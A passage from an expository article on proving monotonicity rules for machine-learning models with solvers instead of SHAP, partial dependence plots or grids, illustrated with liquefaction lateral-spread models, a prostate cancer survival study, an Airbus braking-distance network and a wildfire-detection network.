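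Finding such a site is the harder task. SHAP doesn't help with sites outside the data set, but the solver does. Kumar overstates the solver's result by saying it proves that any input with groundwater below 5 m violates the rule, when it proves only that at least one such input does.

### A violation five metres wide

Kumar also checked rule C by brute force, running the unconstrained boosted model on evenly spaced grids of increasing size. The largest grid had 200 values per feature, or 1.6 billion points, of which about 33 million met the rule's conditions. Searching this grid took 184 seconds and found no violation. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, at a site 2.501 km from the river with shaking of 0.33 g and an almost flat surface. The model gives this site a 54% probability of spreading.

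The grid missed the violation because the violation occupies a strip only 5 m wide, from 2.500 to 2.505 km, on slopes below 0.05%. The grid had 200 values between 0 and 3.29 km, and the nearest ones to the strip were 2.496 and 2.513 km. A fine enough grid would have included a point in the strip, but nobody knew in advance how fine it had to be.

The threshold-based grid described earlier would cover every prediction the model can make. The model's 100 trees have 2,380 leaves, and therefore 2,280 splits. With four features, the grid would need at most about 106 billion points, or 66 times as many as Kumar's largest grid. Evaluating them would take a lot of computation but is feasible, and would give a proof for rules A, C and D. With ten features and the same number of splits, the maximum rises to about 4 × 10²³ points, far too many to evaluate.

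### Do the extra violations matter?

Only four training sites meet the conditions of rule C and only one meets those of rule D, and none of these sites spread. The counterexamples to the two rules are nearly the same site, so the unconstrained boosted model's failures on C and D are better counted as one fault. If the model fails only within the 5 m strip, raising the distance limit from 2.50 to 2.51 km would make it pass both rules.

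Deep groundwater is rare too. In the 2024 data set, only 117 of the 6,505 sites had groundwater deeper than 3.7 m. But the violation of rule A doesn't depend on the exact limit. Kumar tried seven limits from 3 to 6 m, and the unconstrained boosted model failed at each. (The failure at 6 m implies the other six, because groundwater deeper than 6 m is also deeper than 3 m.)

A reviewer who cares only about sites like those in the data could reasonably ignore the violation of rule C. But if engineers mean to use the hazard model in later earthquakes, limiting the domain to the data would be a weak choice, because all the sites come from one event and the next could easily bring weak shaking to flat ground 2.5 km from a river.

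The size of these violations is also uncertain, because the solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst. For rule A on the unconstrained boosted model, Kumar reports one counterexample with a probability of 52% and another with 91%. Kumar says that the fully constrained EBM breaks rule A by a thin margin, based on a site with a probability of 50.3%, a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g. Since the model is monotone in all four features, its highest prediction under rule A must occur with groundwater just below 5 m, at the river's edge, on the steepest slope and with the strongest shaking. Running the model once with those values would give the true margin, and the same method can settle a threshold rule for any model that is monotone in every feature.

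### Why the constraints cost so much accuracy

The constraints lowered accuracy by between 9.6 and 13.2 percentage points. None of the 33 versions combined an accuracy above 80% with full compliance.

The 2024 study suggests that the constrained models lose accuracy because, in these data, very strong shaking is associated with sites that, for other reasons, did not spread. A model that predicts lower risk under very strong shaking therefore gets more test sites right, but a monotone model can't use that pattern. The test sites come from the same earthquake as the training sites, though, so the loss in accuracy doesn't show that the constrained models would do worse in the next one.

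In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) tried a milder remedy. Their EBM also used elevation, and its curve for shaking peaked near 0.46 g and turned strongly negative above 0.51 g. They replaced the curves for shaking and groundwater with smooth monotone ones and the curve for distance with a step. They also corrected the parts of three pair terms that differed most from physical expectations. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.0%.

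After the edit, a SHAP plot showed contributions that rose with shaking, as the researchers wanted. But they had not changed the pair term for elevation and shaking, which had been the most influential term in the original model. At some elevations, that term could still outweigh the rising main curve. The SHAP plot doesn't rule this out, and the researchers did not run a solver on the edited model.

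Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict survival ten years after treatment. They asked clinicians which features should have a monotone effect and trained boosted trees with those constraints, without losing performance. They define a violation as a partial dependence plot that runs the wrong way, so they don't count any violation that averaging hides.

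### A braking-distance network

An example from aviation shows what a solver can add when a model is already known not to be monotone. Vidot's thesis with Airbus, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), examined a small neural network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The network has 15 inputs and two layers of 30 and 29 units. Its estimate must not fall when the state of the brakes gets worse.

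Plots of single features are unsuited to this rule even before any averaging, because the inputs that describe the brakes change together. Each of the four brakes can be normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released, in order of increasing damage. Ten of the inputs count the brakes in each state and compare the left and right sides, so several inputs change when one brake goes from normal to altered. A PD plot for the number of altered brakes would raise that number from zero to one but leave the number of normal brakes at four, so the inputs would describe an aircraft with five brakes.

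Vidot divided the space of possible comparisons into parts and used a MILP solver on each. If the solver found no violation, the network obeyed the rule throughout that part. If it found violations but no compliant pair, the rule failed throughout. Otherwise, Vidot split the part further. The shares that certainly fail and that might fail give a lower and an upper limit on the extent of the problem:

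| Round | Parts in the full division | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

All five rounds took less than ten hours on a laptop. The percentages weight each part equally, so they don't measure how often a real landing would be affected.

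At a failure rate of 1.39%, 300 random comparisons drawn evenly from these parts would find a violation about 98% of the time. The solver proved that the rule holds on at least 98.39% of the space and listed the places where it may not. Vidot argues that such a network could still be part of a certified aircraft if another, conventionally certified function takes over in those places. Plots came last, as a way for brake experts to explore the violations the solver had located.

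### Proving one curve at a time

In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches differently. They study a neural network that detects wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. Its confidence should not fall as the fire's signal gets stronger. To test this, they add a fire signal to a real background image and let a solver vary only the signal's strength. Each check covers one curve, much like an ICE curve, but at every strength in the range instead of only at grid values.

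The solvers settled every such check in less than five minutes. The rule they check is weaker than monotonicity because it compares each score only with the score at the original strength. A score that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then drops to 0.7 would pass. Each proof also covers only one background image and one fire pattern.
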